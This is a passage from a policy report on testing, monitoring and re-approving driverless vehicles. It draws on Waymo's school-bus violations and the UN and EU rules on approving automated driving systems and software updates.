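Ordinary tests could easily miss this fault because they tend to end at the moment of impact. The search programs that look for crashes, for instance, stop a run once they find one. The Austrian rule on legal blame could also miss it. Another driver caused the first collision, so the Cruise car might have passed the scenario before it showed the behavior that the company later had to correct. A challenge test for the shuttle should therefore continue for at least a minute after any impact.

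### Stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By then, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. In one case, a child was still in the road. The district said that five of the violations happened in November, after Waymo had told it about software changes meant to fix the problem.

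In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars and said all of them had received the repair by 17 November. The district recorded more violations after that date, so the repair had evidently not fully fixed the fault. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

A challenger could certainly have thought to test the car around a stopped school bus. School buses run every weekday, the rule is in every learner's handbook and the people at risk are children. The Atlanta case would have taken more thought. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway its car was pulling out of, and that neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible from there. A driving examiner might have thought of testing approaches from behind and from the opposite lane, but a bus driver would know how often cars pull out of driveways beside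 a bus.

One successful test of each variant would still not have been enough, because the cars evidently stopped for many buses. If a car illegally passes one stopped bus in 50, a challenger who stages ten encounters has an 82% chance of seeing no violation (0.98¹⁰). Confirming a repair takes far more tests than finding the fault. By the zero-failure rule, showing that a car meets a limit of one violation per 1,000 buses takes about 3,000 random encounters without a violation, or a month of track tests at 96 a day.

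The failure rate is unknown because the district's count doesn't include how many stopped buses the cars met. Consumer Reports likewise says that crash reports can't be used to evaluate safety without the distance driven. It also wants makers to report whether a remote assistant was involved, which would help investigators tell whether the software or a person made the mistake.

### How monitoring can miss a fault

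Under the UN rules, a maker must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, report serious events soon afterwards and report wider trends periodically. To find trends before anyone is hurt, the maker needs to watch for warning signs, such as cars that follow too closely.

The European Commission tested two of these measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers, according to a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the measure ranks the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is useful, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that false alarms could outnumber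 real ones even at a low false-alarm rate.

Neither measure would have revealed the problem with the school buses. A car that passes a stationary bus with two metres to spare on an empty road has no vehicle close ahead and is not about to hit anything. The Austin district found the violations because its buses had cameras. For the shuttle, an authority should therefore collect reports from teachers, bus drivers and farmers as well as from the maker. A challenger could turn each credible report into a new test, and the authority could require the maker to run it on the current software.

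### When an approval has to be reopened

In European and UN practice, the manufacturer first assesses whether a software update affects an approved function. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one. TÜV Austria's certificate would be stricter, since every change to the model would trigger a follow-up audit.

The UN group has left the thresholds for updates to a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029. The Netherlands has suggested that authorities regulate how companies develop and change their AI models, so that each model update would not need a new approval. Companies could then install repairs sooner, which would matter if the shuttle's maker learned in January that low sun hides children and would otherwise have to wait until April for permission to install a repair. But the Austin repairs show the risk of relying on the maker's own assurance.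 A reasonable compromise would let the maker install an urgent repair under temporary restrictions, such as a lower speed near the school, until assessors have repeated the earlier tests.

Updates are hardest to judge when a single trained network handles everything from the camera images to the steering. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan told the group in October that such systems make it difficult to reproduce behaviour and find the cause of an accident. If the maker retrains such a network to handle low sun, an assessor can't confine the new tests to perception.

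A new area can undermine an approval even if the software stays the same. Suppose the village extends the route by two kilometres to a railway station, and the new stretch includes a level crossing. The maker's tests contain no trains, so they no longer support the claim that the shuttle is safe throughout its operating domain. An assessor would have to examine the crossing and the new traffic that the station brings to the old part of the route. In the EU, national and local authorities still decide where a driverless service may run, even after the driving system is approved.

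Authorities can also act when nothing about the vehicle or its route has changed. California suspended the Cruise permits within 22 days of the crash. Under the UN system, a country that finds a fault in an approved vehicle must tell the authority that granted the approval, which must then ensure that the maker corrects it. This again depends on competence, because the country where the shuttle runs may receive the first reports of trouble while the people who understand its safety case work for an authority elsewhere.

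In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA called the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology". Individual approvals could also be provisional. The UN's cyber security rules already limit the certificate for a maker's management system to three years, the same term the Austrian proposal suggests. When the shuttle's certificate expired, the next challengers could use three winters of service records to design their tests.
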